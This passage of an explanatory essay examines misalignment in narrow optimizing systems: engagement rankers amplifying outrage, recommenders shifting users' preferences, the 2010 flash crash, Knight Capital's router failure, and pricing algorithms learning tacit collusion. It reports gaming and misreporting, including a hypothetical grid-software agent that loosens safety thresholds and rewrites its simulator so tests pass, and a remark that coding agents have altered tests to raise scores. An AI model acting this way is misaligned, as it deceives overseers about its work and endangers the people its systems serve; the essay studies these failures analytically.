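Recommenders can also raise their scores by changing their users, because people react to what they see. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) uses the term in its title for a change in a system's inputs caused by the system's own behaviour. Suppose developers score a recommender on how accurately it predicts clicks. It can raise its score by making better predictions or by making users easier to predict, and the score does not show which happened. Such shifts are sometimes intended, as when a collision alarm changes its own data by preventing crashes.

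A very simple system can cause a harmful shift. De Pasquale, Dean and Frasca (2026), in *Recommender Systems as Control Systems*, describe a platform that recommends one type of content, such as political news. Each user has an opinion between 0 and 1, and every recommendation pulls it a little way towards the content shown:

new opinion = (1 − α) × old opinion + α × content shown

The number α sets how impressionable people are. The recommender only matches current taste, showing content at 1 to users whose taste is above 0.5 and content at 0 to everyone else. With α at 0.1, two users who start at 0.51 and 0.49 reach 0.83 and 0.17 after ten recommendations, and 0.94 and 0.06 after twenty. The rule moves users with nearly identical tastes to almost opposite ones without any learning or forecasting.

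In the same model, showing random content a fifth of the time stops opinions from settling at the extremes. But it also lowers engagement, so a platform that judges its recommender by engagement would tend to remove the random content. The model leaves out a lot. De Pasquale and colleagues point out that people also engage with things that offend or enrage them, and real users may not drift towards whatever they are shown.

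A recommender can also change who uses it without changing anyone's mind. In another of their examples, two groups of about 500 users each share a platform. In each round, members of the first group have a 50% chance of getting a recommendation, and members of the second have a 40% chance. Users who get none leave, and the newcomers who replace them resemble the users already there. Over time, the second group can shrink to a small fraction of the audience, leaving the platform with little data on the people it served badly.

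#### Hiding the incentive

Developers might hope to prevent all this by rewarding a system only for its immediate results, so that it gains nothing from changing its future inputs. Krueger and colleagues tested this with a repeated game in which a learner either cooperates or defects. Defecting earns half a point more in the current round, but cooperating raises the next round's reward by a full point. Cooperation stands for the unwanted behaviour, because it gives up reward now to make later inputs more favourable. A learner whose training counts only the current round should always defect, and simple learners did.

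The researchers then added an outer loop to the training, which ran learners side by side and regularly replaced the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. When there were many of them, the learners often came to cooperate, even though the reward had not changed and none of them looked ahead. Learners that had been cooperating tended to be in a better position when the loop compared scores, so it copied them more often.

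Q-learning, a simple form of reinforcement learning that keeps a running estimate of the reward from each action, failed without any outer loop. It cooperated 80–90% of the time in three of five runs. Because it usually repeated its last action, its estimates credited cooperating with some of the reward that earlier cooperation had produced.

Krueger and colleagues also built a toy news recommender in which articles affect both users' interests and their loyalty to the service. Adding the outer loop made the recommender more accurate, but it also made users' interests change more and the audience change faster. These extra changes appeared only in recommenders with more than 60% accuracy, so a less accurate one could have passed a safety test that a more accurate one would fail. Moving learners between separate copies of the environment largely fixed the problem in the game but not in the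 news simulation.

#### What users lose

*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) measures the harm to simulated users. It compares a short-sighted recommender with one trained to maximize engagement over a longer period, and scores users' choices both by their preferences at the time and by their initial preferences.

| Recommender | Engagement, by current preferences | Value of the same choices, by initial preferences |
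|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted | 5.71 | 1.99 |
| Long-term | 7.49 | −0.08 |
| Long-term, with a penalty for shifting preferences | 5.28 | 6.21 |

The long-term recommender got 31% more engagement, but its users ended up with choices that were worth nothing by their original standards. The short-sighted recommender shifted preferences in the same direction, though less. Foresight therefore made the harm worse but wasn't necessary for it. The penalty removed most of the harm and reduced the long-term recommender's engagement by about 30%.

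Initial preferences are a crude standard, since people often change their minds for good reasons. Carroll and colleagues also designed the simulation so that users with certain tastes were more predictable, which meant that steering people towards those tastes could improve the recommender's results. Their work shows that the mechanism can operate, but only field evidence can show how strong it is in real feeds.

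### What limits the damage?

A defender of narrow systems can reply that a weak optimizer with few options can do only limited harm. The CoastRunners boat, for example, couldn't damage anything outside the game.

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, give this reply a mathematical basis. They study systems with a fixed objective that scores outcomes rather than the actions that lead to them. In their model, catastrophe comes from a system's competence. An untrained robot that moves at random will probably fall over and lie there, whatever its objective, while an extremely capable robot with a badly chosen objective might rearrange the world to satisfy it.

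One example is a coding agent that maintains the software for an electricity grid. Its objective rewards fewer power cuts and code that passes simulated tests. An agent acting at random would struggle to get a single change accepted. A very capable one might notice that most power cuts are protective shutdowns, loosen the safety thresholds that trigger them, and rewrite the simulator so that the tests still pass. Coding agents have already altered tests to improve their scores. Engineers could rule out this trick once they had seen it, but they couldn't list every other trick in advance.

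The main theorem puts a minimum on how much a designer would have to specify to make such an objective safe. Roughly:

information needed ≥ information needed to identify one safe outcome ÷ chance that a given outcome is attainable

If any particular outcome has a one-in-a-million chance of being attainable, the designer in effect has to describe about a million safe outcomes. This assumes that the system finds the best possible action for its score, and that learning whether one outcome is good reveals nothing about the others, or at most about a group of similar ones. Real objectives generalise more flexibly, so the theorem is more useful as evidence that the danger grows with capability than as an estimate of how much designers would have to specify.

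Marklund and colleagues also prove that under mild conditions a suitable proxy, optimized gently enough, does better than no AI. For example, if the help desk starts with one unit on speed and nine on accuracy, stopping the optimization anywhere before x reaches 9 leaves it better off than when it started. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) tests a rule for stopping training early and finds that the potential gain from stopping is larger where the proxy and the true reward diverge more.

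Restricting a system's options can also make a bad proxy harmless. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming* calls a proxy unhackable if raising it can never lower the true reward. Almost no proxy qualifies when a system can choose any behaviour, including random mixtures, but some do when it has a finite list of options. If the help desk could choose only between two and five units on speed, five would get the higher measured score and would also be the better choice.

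But a short list of options is no guarantee. The recommender that split its users into extremes had only two, and it did its damage by repeating them. If harms simply add up, the most damage a system can do before someone corrects it is:

worst harm per action × actions per hour × number of copies × hours until correction

Suppose a ranker shows 100 posts a day to each of a billion people, and each bad choice of post costs the user a hundredth of a cent. The ranker can then do up to $10 million of damage a day, though no single choice does noticeable harm. A program that controls one patient's insulin pump acts on only one person, but a single wrong dose can kill that person.

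Narrowness can reduce the first factor by limiting the available actions. It doesn't limit speed or the number of copies, and narrow systems are often cheap to run at enormous scale. The formula also underestimates harms when they compound, which can happen when each recommendation acts on a user whom earlier ones have already influenced.

The limit can also shift when developers improve a system without changing its objective. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) trained agents on flawed proxies for the true objective in four simulated environments. They varied model size, training time, how finely the agent could control its actions, and how noisy its observations were. More capable agents often scored higher on the proxy but lower on the true objective. In some cases, the true reward dropped sharply once capability passed a threshold, so a weak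 system's good record is poor evidence of how a stronger version with the same objective would behave.

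## What have recommender systems shown?

The algorithms that rank social media feeds are the largest real-world test of whether a system with a fixed objective can do harm without reasoning. Billions of people use these feeds, and researchers can compare them with feeds that order posts differently. Their experiments show that algorithms that rank posts for engagement promote angry, divisive ones, including political posts that users say they don't want. The evidence that ranking algorithms also change people's political attitudes is weaker and more mixed.

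### How a feed ranker works

X, formerly Twitter, has published code for its main feed, "For You". JOPR's *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a developer's analysis of the version from August 2026, describes how the feed picks posts:

1. The system gathers a few thousand candidate posts, some from accounts the user follows and some from strangers.
2. A model predicts how likely the user is to do each of about sixty things with each post, such as liking it, replying to it or reporting it.
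3. The system multiplies each prediction by a weight that X has chosen, and adds up the results to get a score for the post.
4. After some adjustments, it sorts the posts by score, keeps the top 50 and shows about 35 of them.

The core of this is a weighted sum:

score = (weight of a like × chance of a like) + (weight of a reply × chance of a reply) + …

A like has a weight of 0.5, a reply 5 and a report −234. The weight for a report is so large because people rarely report posts, which means the predicted chance of a report is usually tiny.

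Suppose someone the user follows has posted holiday photos, and a stranger has posted a political insult. With made-up probabilities, the scores might look like this:

| | Holiday photos | Political insult |
|---|---|---|
| Like (weight 0.5) | 10% chance, adds 0.050 | 2% chance, adds 0.010 |
| Reply (weight 5) | 1% chance, adds 0.050 | 5% chance, adds 0.250 |
| Report (weight −234) | No chance, adds 0 | 0.02% chance, subtracts 0.047 |
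| Sum | 0.100 | 0.213 |
| After a 25% cut for posts from strangers | 0.100 | 0.160 |

The user is five times as likely to like the photos, but the insult ranks higher because the user is more likely to reply to it. The formula has one basic weight for all replies, so an angry reply counts as much as a friendly one.

X's ranking model is adapted from Grok-1, an LLM, according to *X algorithm*, xAI's own description of the code. The ranker is still narrow, because it only predicts what users will do with posts. Its objective stays fixed until X's engineers change the weights given to each predicted action, which they do from time to time. In 2023, a like was worth half a retweet and a reply that the post's author answered was worth 75 retweets, according to *What can we learn from Twitter's open source algorithm?* by CSMaP, a research centre at New York University.

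Researchers have to look at people's feeds to find out which posts a ranker promotes, because reading its code does not reveal this. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* explains that a ranker finds patterns in users' past behaviour, so the data it learns from matter much more than the code.

### Which posts do rankers promote?

A user's feed may be full of angry posts because of the ranker or because the user chose to follow angry people. To separate these causes, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) compared two feeds for each user in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*. In February 2023, they recruited 806 American Twitter users, who installed a browser extension that collected the first ten tweets Twitter's ranker would have shown them. The researchers also collected the ten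 newest tweets from accounts each user followed. Users then saw all the tweets in random order and answered questions about each one, including whether they wanted to see tweets like it on Twitter.

Milli and colleagues report the differences in standard deviations (SD), a measure of how much scores typically vary. If the scores follow a bell curve, an increase of 0.24 SD moves a tweet from the 50th percentile to about the 59th.

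| What users reported | Ranker's tweets compared with the newest tweets |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed, all tweets | +0.47 SD |
| Anger expressed, political tweets | +0.75 SD |
| Partisanship | +0.24 SD |
| Hostility towards the reader's political opponents | +0.24 SD |
| Reader's opinion of those opponents after reading | −0.17 SD |
| Wanting to see such tweets, all tweets | +0.06 SD |
| Wanting to see such tweets, political tweets | −0.18 SD |

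The last two rows matter most for judging misalignment. Overall, users liked the ranker's choices slightly better than the newest tweets and reported feeling a little happier after reading them, so the proxy was of some use. But for political tweets, the ranker did worse than showing the newest ones, even though Twitter's own tests had found that people spent more time on the site with the ranker on.

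The study measured only short-term reactions, and reading twenty tweets in a survey is different from scrolling past them. Its participants were also younger and more likely to be Democrats than Twitter users in general.

A later experiment followed people for longer. William Brady of Northwestern University and colleagues published it in *Nature* in May 2026. They used Bluesky, a social network whose open design let them build rankers of their own. According to Northwestern University's *‘Diversifying’ social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment*, the team recruited 2,000 Democrats and Republicans and randomly assigned each to one of three feeds for eight weeks around the 2024 US presidential election:

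- an engagement feed, which they designed to resemble those of X and Meta
- a chronological feed with the newest posts first
- a "diversified extremity" feed, which ranked prolific posters and toxic posts lower and constructive dialogue higher

Compared with the chronological feed, the engagement feed increased moral outrage and political content by about 37% before the election and nearly 80% after it. These are relative increases. If 25% of posts in the chronological feed were political, a 37% increase would raise that share to about 34%, and an 80% increase would raise it to 45%.

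The engagement feed also distorted its users' beliefs about one another. They came to see their network as more hostile to the other party and underestimated how inappropriate other people found toxic posts.

Bluesky's users lean left, and the researchers wrote the engagement ranker themselves, so the exact percentages may not apply to other networks. But unlike in audits of commercial feeds, the researchers knew what each ranker was optimizing and assigned people to feeds at random. Together with the Twitter audit, the experiment is strong evidence that optimizing for engagement shows people more outrage than they get from the accounts they follow.

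### Replies from people who disagree

A system that predicts people's behaviour can show them political posts they don't want. Part of the reason may be that people often reply to posts because they object to them.

*Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) studied 715 American X users in September and October 2024. Participants filled in a questionnaire about 19 basic values, such as tolerance, dominance and hedonism, and installed an extension that recorded their feeds. The researchers compared each user's values with those expressed in the posts. Posts from accounts that users followed tended to match their values. But the For You feed was more likely to amplify posts that conflicted with a user's values than posts that matched them (Stanford University, *How 'For You' feeds amplify outrage*).

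The conflict with participants' values came mainly from replies. 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026) reports that most participants liked and reposted posts, then saw more like them. Replies made up only 6.8% of engagement, but people often replied to posts that went against their values, and the ranker seemed to learn disproportionately from those replies.

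Replies made up only 6.8% of engagement, but if the rest were all likes, replies would contribute about 42% of the total score under X's August 2026 weights. The real mix is more complicated, but a small number of arguments could clearly have a large effect on what someone sees.

This pattern was stronger among Democrats. Epstein told 404 Media that this could be because X has more right-wing content or because Democrats reply more often to posts they disagree with. The study was observational, so it can't prove that replying causes the feed to get worse. Seeing more infuriating posts could also lead people to reply more.

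#### X's change to the reply weight

In August 2026, after the study came out, X's former head of product, Nikita Bier, gave an explanation that fits this account. Bier said the reply predictor had been the largest contributor to "ragebait", posts that provoke anger to attract engagement. X had known that angry replies were making people see more ragebait. According to Bier, X had boosted the predictor 15-fold for friends' posts the month before, and this had cut ragebait by roughly 90%.

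That figure comes from the company. In the statement that 404 Media quotes, Bier doesn't define ragebait or say how X measured it. The published code also differs from the description. JOPR found that X adds 15 to the usual reply weight of 5, which makes it four times as large, not fifteen. The bonus applies only to original posts by people the user follows who also follow the user.

X did show people more posts from accounts they follow. The blogger Zvi (2026), in *Twitter Thoughts For You*, found that these posts made up 37% of the first 300 items in one For You feed after the change, up from 27% in April. But this is only one feed, and the count doesn't measure how angry the posts were.

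If the two people in the example followed each other, the holiday photos would now score 0.25, above the insult at 0.16. But X would give a friend's infuriating post the same bonus as a friendly one, so the ranker would be no better at distinguishing anger from interest.

If Bier's figure is roughly right, much of the ragebait on X came from a single weight. Outside researchers could test this by repeating Epstein and colleagues' measurements on feeds from before and after July 2026.

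### Do feeds change people's minds?

The best-known evidence that rankers have little effect on political attitudes comes from Facebook and Instagram. During the 2020 US election, academics worked with Meta, which owns both, to change consenting users' feeds. Andrew Guess and colleagues gave some of these users a chronological feed (*How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, 2023). They spent about half as much time on the platforms as users with the usual ranker, according to Inquirer's *Facebook's algorithm not influencing beliefs, study finds*, but their political attitudes did not detectably change.

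Users of the chronological feed saw less uncivil content on Facebook but more political and untrustworthy content on both platforms, so the feed was not clearly better to read either.

Two related experiments also found no change in attitudes. *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (Nyhan, Settle and colleagues, 2023) tested showing people less content from sources that shared their politics. Another team reduced the number of reshared posts. The Niskanen Center's podcast with Guess, *Are claims that social media polarizes us overblown?*, concludes from these results that the algorithm may not be the cause of polarization.

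After the election, Facebook made temporary emergency changes to its ranker to limit false claims of voter fraud. *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* argues that Guess and colleagues failed to account for this, and finds that the changes reduced the amount of misinformation in the feed. For part of its duration, then, the study compared the chronological feed with a version of Facebook's ranker that showed less misinformation than usual. This matters most for the results about what people saw, but it's less clear how much it would have affected their attitudes.

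#### Switching the ranker on and off

A more basic problem is that the Meta experiment only switched a ranker off. If a feed had already influenced people over several years, a few months without it might not reverse the effect.

Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X’s feed algorithm*, tested both directions. X let users choose between a ranked feed and a chronological one, so some people were already using each. In the summer of 2023, the researchers randomly assigned 4,965 American users to one or the other for about seven weeks and paid them to stay on it. Among the 1,206 who had been using the chronological feed, those assigned to the ranked feed became more conservative on several questions than those who stayed:

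- They were 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritize issues that Republicans consider important, such as inflation, immigration and crime.
- They were 5.5 points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable.
- They were 7.4 points less likely to have a positive view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky.

On an index combining all the questions about policies and current events, the shift was 0.12 standard deviations, which would move a person from the 50th percentile to about the 55th. The other 3,759 participants had started on the ranked feed, and switching them to the chronological feed had no significant effect on their political attitudes.

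Gauthier and colleagues found a plausible reason for the difference. The ranked feed showed posts by news organizations 58% less often than the chronological feed and posts by political activists 27% more often. It also showed conservative posts 20% more often and liberal posts 3% more often. People newly exposed to the ranked feed started following more conservative activists. By the end of the study, their chronological feeds contained 60% more posts from conservative accounts than the feeds of people who had never switched. Someone who turned the ranking off would therefore keep seeing posts from accounts they had followed while it was on.

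This is a real-world case of a recommender changing the conditions under which it later operates. It also makes the Meta result less reassuring, because an experiment that only turns the ranker off would miss an effect that lasts afterward. However, the finding could instead reflect differences between users. Those who had chosen the chronological feed were older, better educated and heavier users of X. Adjusting for such differences did not change the results, but these users may also have differed in ways the researchers couldn't measure, such as how they react to unfamiliar posts.

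Whether a shift to the right counts as harm depends on the reader's politics. The finding matters here because a ranker changed people's opinions about a war and a criminal investigation, even though its formula scored only their likes, replies and similar actions.

#### What stayed the same

Gauthier and colleagues found no effect on which party people supported or on affective polarization, which is how much more warmly people feel towards their own party than towards the other. Their estimates were precise enough to rule out large effects over seven weeks. People's views on current events may be easier to change than their party loyalties.

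Brady's experiment also found that the engagement feed did not significantly change how often participants posted, liked or shared things, although it changed what they saw and what they believed about others. *Engagement-based algorithms disrupt human social norm learning* describes four earlier studies, with 7,295 participants, which had suggested that it might. Participants in a simulated social network saw more moral and emotional political posts, overestimated how normal it was to post them, and said they intended to post more themselves. Beliefs about others also changed on the real network in Brady's experiment, but in a different way. The simulated studies measured intentions to post, which are easier to shift than habits.

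The longest of these experiments also found a small effect. In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) changed the feeds of 9,386 American users of Facebook, Reddit and X for up to six months around the 2024 election. They tested five alternative rankers, which used language models to find posts that might bridge political divides or inform people. On average, the rankers narrowed the gap between people's feelings towards the two parties by about 1.5 degrees on a 100-point scale. The gap has widened by about that much every two and a half years in recent decades, but the effect is only 0.03 standard deviations. They found no effect on well-being, news knowledge or support for political violence.

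All these experiments are limited because they change what some people read while almost everyone else keeps posting under the old ranker's incentives. Milli and colleagues measured only one point in time, and a ranker that rewards angry posts may lead people to write more of them. In that case, even a chronological feed would contain more anger than it would have without the ranker. Stray and colleagues expect that their rankers would have a larger effect if a platform used them for everyone. This is plausible, but nobody can test it without changing a whole network.

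In *Misunderstanding the harms of online misinformation*, Budak, Nyhan and colleagues (2024) review the research and conclude that people often exaggerate how much harmful content the average user sees, how far algorithms are responsible for it, and how much social media causes problems such as polarization. For example, many people believed YouTube's recommendations drew viewers towards extremism, but later studies found that people often reached extreme channels through subscriptions and links from other sites.

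The most clearly demonstrated harm is therefore fairly modest. Engagement rankers show people angrier political posts than they want and distort their picture of their opponents. A ranker can also influence some political opinions, at least on X. Claims that rankers are a major cause of polarization go well beyond what these experiments support.

### How much is the company's choice?

X's ranker predicted replies, and X's formula counted replies in a post's favor. The ranker could therefore provoke anger without understanding it or intending to. This shows that a system can be misaligned without reasoning, though people had to choose the objective.

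Engineers can choose a bad weight without wanting its effects. Those who decided to reward replies may not have expected arguments to dominate, since replies are a reasonable sign of interest when friends talk about a holiday. Stanford University quotes Michael Bernstein, the senior researcher on the Epstein study, as saying that platforms misinterpret every kind of engagement as a desire for more of the same. An unintended effect becomes more like a decision once a company knows about it and leaves the formula unchanged.

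Commercial incentives make that more likely. *Social Drivers and Algorithmic Mechanisms on Digital Media* notes that companies usually choose what to optimize with the aim of maximizing profit for themselves and advertisers. Yet replacing engagement as the sole objective may hurt their business less than they fear. In Brady's experiment, users of the diversified feed reported enjoying Bluesky more after the election than users of the engagement feed. In the experiment by Stray and colleagues, daily use rose by 0.32 minutes on X and fell by 0.37 minutes on Facebook and 0.2 minutes on Reddit, but participants also reported slightly fewer positive experiences.

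Many platforms already consider more than engagement when ranking posts. Milli and colleagues describe a workshop of 18 experts on seven large platforms, who agreed that many companies use surveys to predict which posts people will say they value. They also agreed that using these predictions can make people more likely to keep using a platform. Engagement still dominates, partly because companies get far more clicks than survey answers.

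A company that wanted to replace its recommender's objective would still have to find a better one. Milli and colleagues simulated an alternative by ranking each user's tweets by whether the user had said they wanted them. The new feed was less angry and less partisan, almost entirely because it left out tweets from the user's political opponents and tweets attacking the user's own side. Attacks on the opponents remained about as common. The study had only about twenty tweets per user to choose from, so a platform with thousands of candidates might do better. Even so, people's stated wishes are also a proxy, and they may omit things society needs, such as exposure to civil disagreement.

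The political tilt Gauthier and colleagues found is harder to attribute. They studied X after Elon Musk bought it, and note that such effects depend partly on what a platform's owner wants. However, an earlier study they cite found that Twitter's ranker already favoured right-wing content when the company introduced it in 2016. The tilt could therefore come from the owner's preferences, what gets engagement, or both, and an experiment on the finished feed can't separate these.

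Responsibility for the reply weight is easier to assign. Outsiders could see in 2023 that Twitter's formula strongly favoured replies, and Milli and colleagues collected their evidence of angrier feeds in February of that year. By Bier's account, X changed the weight for friends' posts in July 2026. An engineer could have edited that number at any time in between, and nothing about the ranker would have prevented it, so the company was responsible for the delay. But if Gauthier and colleagues are right about how the influence persists, changing the number can't fully reverse the effects, because many users will still be following accounts that the old formula led them to.

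## What have trading and pricing algorithms shown?

Trading algorithms can do harm much faster than feed rankers, and the harm is easier to measure because it is in dollars. Official records describe two accidents in detail, the flash crash of 2010 and the failure of Knight Capital's order router in 2012. Neither involved a program that could reason about the world. Algorithms can also learn to stop competing with one another, a slower problem that researchers have studied mainly in simulations.

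### The flash crash

On 6 May 2010, US share prices plunged within minutes and recovered almost as quickly. *The Flash Crash* (Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin, 2016) reports that, in extreme cases, shares in the consulting firm Accenture fell from about $40 to one cent and returned to nearly $40 within four minutes, and Apple briefly traded at almost $100,000 a share.

The staffs of two US regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), jointly investigated and published their findings that September. *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, quotes the central passage. At 2:32 p.m. in New York, a mutual fund company, which journalists later identified as Waddell & Reed, started a program to sell 75,000 "E-mini" contracts worth about $4.1 billion. An E-mini is a futures contract whose value follows the S&P 500, an index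 of large US companies. The company wanted to protect itself against a fall in the shares it owned.

The program was set to sell 9% of the number of contracts traded in the previous minute, regardless of the price or how quickly the sale went. Benefits Canada's *Do We Really Need the Speed?* quotes an explanation that describes this rule as a way to limit the effect on the market, because traders generally expect a sale to be easier when volume is high. The rule therefore used volume as a proxy for the number of willing buyers.

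The trouble is that the program's own sales were part of the volume it followed, and so were the trades they set off. High-frequency traders, firms whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought many of the first contracts, along with other intermediaries. These firms don't hold large positions for long. Kirilenko and colleagues found that their combined holdings never exceeded 6,000 contracts, so they had to sell most of what they bought. Each resale added to the volume, and the program then sold 9% of that too:

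next minute's sales = 9% × (unrelated trading + this minute's sales × times each contract changes hands)

Suppose unrelated trading is steady at 20,000 contracts a minute. These invented figures show how much depends on resales:

| Times each contract changes hands | Sales in minute 1 | Minute 2 | Minute 3 | Eventually |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,800 | 1,962 | 1,977 | Settles at 1,978 |
| 5 | 1,800 | 2,610 | 2,975 | Settles at 3,273 |
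| 12 | 1,800 | 3,744 | 5,844 | Keeps growing |

With more than about eleven trades per contract, the loop has no stable level. In reality, the "unrelated" trading would also grow, because falling prices lead other people to sell.

Trading volume failed as a proxy for willing buyers when it mattered most. By 2:45 p.m. trading was very heavy, but buy orders remained for fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1% of the number at the start of the day. This is the extremal version of Goodhart's law, in which a proxy that is normally reliable stops tracking its target under extreme conditions. The program finished in about twenty minutes, while two sales of similar size in previous months had taken five and six hours.

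#### How much did the program cause?

CME Group (2010), which runs the E-mini market, disputed the regulators' emphasis on this seller. It pointed out that the seller made less than 5% of all sales in the three and a half minutes when prices fell fastest, and that more than half of the program's selling took place while prices were rising again. CME Group had an interest in defending its market, but the figures are a serious objection. If the program's selling caused the crash, it is hard to explain why the market recovered while the selling continued.

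The 5% figure is weaker evidence in the program's favor than it seems. A program that sells 9% of the previous minute's volume will make up only 4.5% of the current minute's volume if trading doubles. The rule would therefore produce a small share at the worst moment if trading was speeding up. The program had also sold about 35,000 contracts by the time prices hit bottom, almost six times as many as the intermediaries were ever willing to hold.

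The recovery is harder to explain, but Kyle and Obizhaeva (2023) offer an answer in *Large Bets and Stock Market Crashes*. When traders notice unusually rapid selling, they suspect that the seller knows of coming bad news, and prices collapse at once. When no bad news arrives, prices rebound even if the selling continues.

Their estimate of the damage is less conclusive. From data on about 400,000 ordinary large orders, they calculate that a sale of this size should lower the price by 0.61%, but the price fell by 5.12% in five minutes. They suggest the difference arose because the program sold about fifteen times faster than usual. But multiplying the estimate by fifteen gives a fall of about 9%, which is more than the actual fall. So the theory makes it plausible, but doesn't show, that one program caused most of the fall.

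In 2015 the US government also charged Navinder Sarao, a trader in London, with "spoofing", or placing orders he intended to cancel so as to mislead others, and said this had contributed to the crash. Aldrich and colleagues checked every order in the E-mini market, millisecond by millisecond. They found many sell orders far from the current price, as the charges implied, but such orders had almost no effect on later prices. They consider it highly unlikely that Sarao caused the crash and find the regulators' account consistent with the data. They add that nobody can rerun the day or inspect most of the programs that were trading.

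Bart Yueshen, who studied the seller's trades with Albert Menkveld, emphasises that the links between markets broke. Traders normally buy an asset where it is cheap and sell it where it is expensive, which keeps prices aligned. According to INSEAD Knowledge's *Warning Tremors Before a Flash Crash*, this stopped working just before the crash, so sellers in one market could no longer reach buyers in another. Yueshen thinks the true cause is still unknown. He also estimates that the seller's program lost the company between $98.6 million and $229.8 million by trading at bad prices.

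The high-frequency traders seem to have traded as usual. Kirilenko and colleagues found that their trading pattern as prices fell was the same as on the previous three days. Aldridge (2026), in *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI*, interprets this evidence as showing that they amplified the crash but did not trigger it. If so, no single program had to malfunction. The danger came from the combination of a crude selling rule and an unsettled market in which many other programs were following their usual rules.

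### Knight Capital

Knight Capital was a large US broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in listed American shares. On 1 August 2012 it lost more than $460 million because of an error in a program called SMARS, a router that split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. The SEC's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013) traces the error back nine years:

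1. In 2003 Knight stopped using a feature of the router called Power Peg but left its code in place.
2. In 2005 engineers moved the function that counted how many shares of an order the router had already bought or sold. Power Peg relied on that count to know when to stop. Nobody retested it.
3. In July 2012 Knight wrote new code for a New York Stock Exchange program. The new code reused the on-off signal that had once activated Power Peg.
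4. A technician copied the new code to seven of the router's eight servers and missed the last one. Knight didn't require anyone to check.

When the market opened on 1 August, seven servers worked correctly. On the eighth server, the signal switched on Power Peg, which sent orders repeatedly without registering that it had already filled them. Another part of Knight's system had the correct count but did not pass it to the router.

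Knight's router sent more than 4 million orders in 45 minutes while trying to fill 212 customer orders, according to the SEC (2013) press release. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 companies, and had sold about $3.15 billion of shares it didn't own in 74 others. The loss averaged roughly $115 for each of the 4 million trades, so almost all the damage came from repetition.

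Staff had several chances to prevent or contain the accident. Before the market opened, an internal system sent 97 emails that mentioned an error with Power Peg, but Knight had not designed them as alerts and nobody acted on them. The account that collected the unwanted shares had a $2 million limit, which it would have passed within the first second at the accident's average pace. But Knight hadn't connected the limit to anything that could stop orders, and the screen that showed the positions didn't show the limits.

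The engineers then made things worse. They suspected the new code and removed it from the seven servers where it was working, so the old code ran on those servers too and more customer orders set off the same fault. Being able to change a system gives little protection if the people changing it don't know what is wrong.

### Bad objective, software fault or missing limits?

In both accidents, a simple program traded far too much in a short time, but the causes were quite different.

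| | Flash crash | Knight Capital |
|---|---|---|
| Objective | Bad: it left out price and time | Reasonable: fill the customers' orders |
| Software | Did what its users specified | Faulty |
| Limits | No lowest price or minimum duration in the selling program | A limit on paper, with no automatic stop |

Only the flash crash involved misalignment. The company wanted to sell at decent prices, but its program targeted a share of trading volume. Knight's router failed to pursue its objective because the part that measured progress towards it was broken, so a better objective would not have helped.

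Both the fund's selling rule and Knight's system lacked limits, which explains the size of the losses better than either the objective or the fault does. A minimum price would have made the fund's rule much less dangerous, and an automatic stop at $2 million would have kept Knight's loss small. The SEC took a similar view of Knight, fining the firm $12 million for lacking controls rather than for making a programming mistake.

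### Algorithms that learn not to compete

Both of those programs followed rules that people had written. A program trained by reinforcement learning can instead discover a profitable strategy that its owners never considered. One such strategy is tacit collusion, in which competitors hold back from competing without agreement or communication.

Modern research on this starts with a 2020 pricing simulation by the economist Emilio Calvano and colleagues. *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* (Tran and Yu, 2026) describes the simulation as a game in which two firms repeatedly set prices, and each firm's share of customers falls smoothly as its price rises above its rival's. Each firm uses Q-learning, the same simple trial-and-error method that produced unwanted behaviour in Krueger and colleagues' experiment.

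The programs learned to keep prices above the competitive level and to punish a rival that undercut them. If one firm cut its price, the other responded with its own cuts, which made the first cut unprofitable. Nobody had programmed them to cooperate or retaliate. Each program's only objective was its own firm's profit, which punishing a rival helped to increase.

#### A cartel of two traders

Financial markets are harder to rig in this way, because random trading can hide what competitors do. Traders could still gain from rigging them, as when two traders privately know that an asset is worth more than its current price. The more they buy, the further they push the price up, and the less they earn on each unit. A trader's "intensity" is the size of its order relative to how far the asset is mispriced.

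Tran and Yu give the benchmarks for a standard version of this market, with the price impact of each order fixed at its competitive level. Two competing traders each choose an intensity of 0.71. A cartel would choose 0.53 each, and each member would earn 9/8 of the competitive profit. The benchmarks imply that each unit bought raises the price by about 0.47 units, which is enough to work out the rest. If the asset is worth 1 more than its current price, then on average:

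| | A's intensity | B's intensity | Rise in price | A's profit | B's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both compete | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.67 | 0.236 | 0.236 |
| Both hold back | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.50 | 0.265 | 0.265 |
| A cheats | 0.80 | 0.53 | 0.63 | 0.298 | 0.199 |

Profit is order size times the remaining gap between the asset's value and its price. Cartel members buy less than competing traders but earn more, each making 0.53 × 0.50 (about 0.27) compared with 0.71 × 0.33 (about 0.23).

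Holding back is unstable, though. If B sticks to 0.53, A does best by raising its intensity to 0.80, which increases A's profit by 0.033 and cuts B's by a quarter. To deter this, B has to reduce A's later profits. Each period in which both go back to competing lowers A's profit by 0.029 compared with the cartel. One such period isn't quite enough to cancel the gain from cheating, but two are, as long as A cares about future profits almost as much as present ones.

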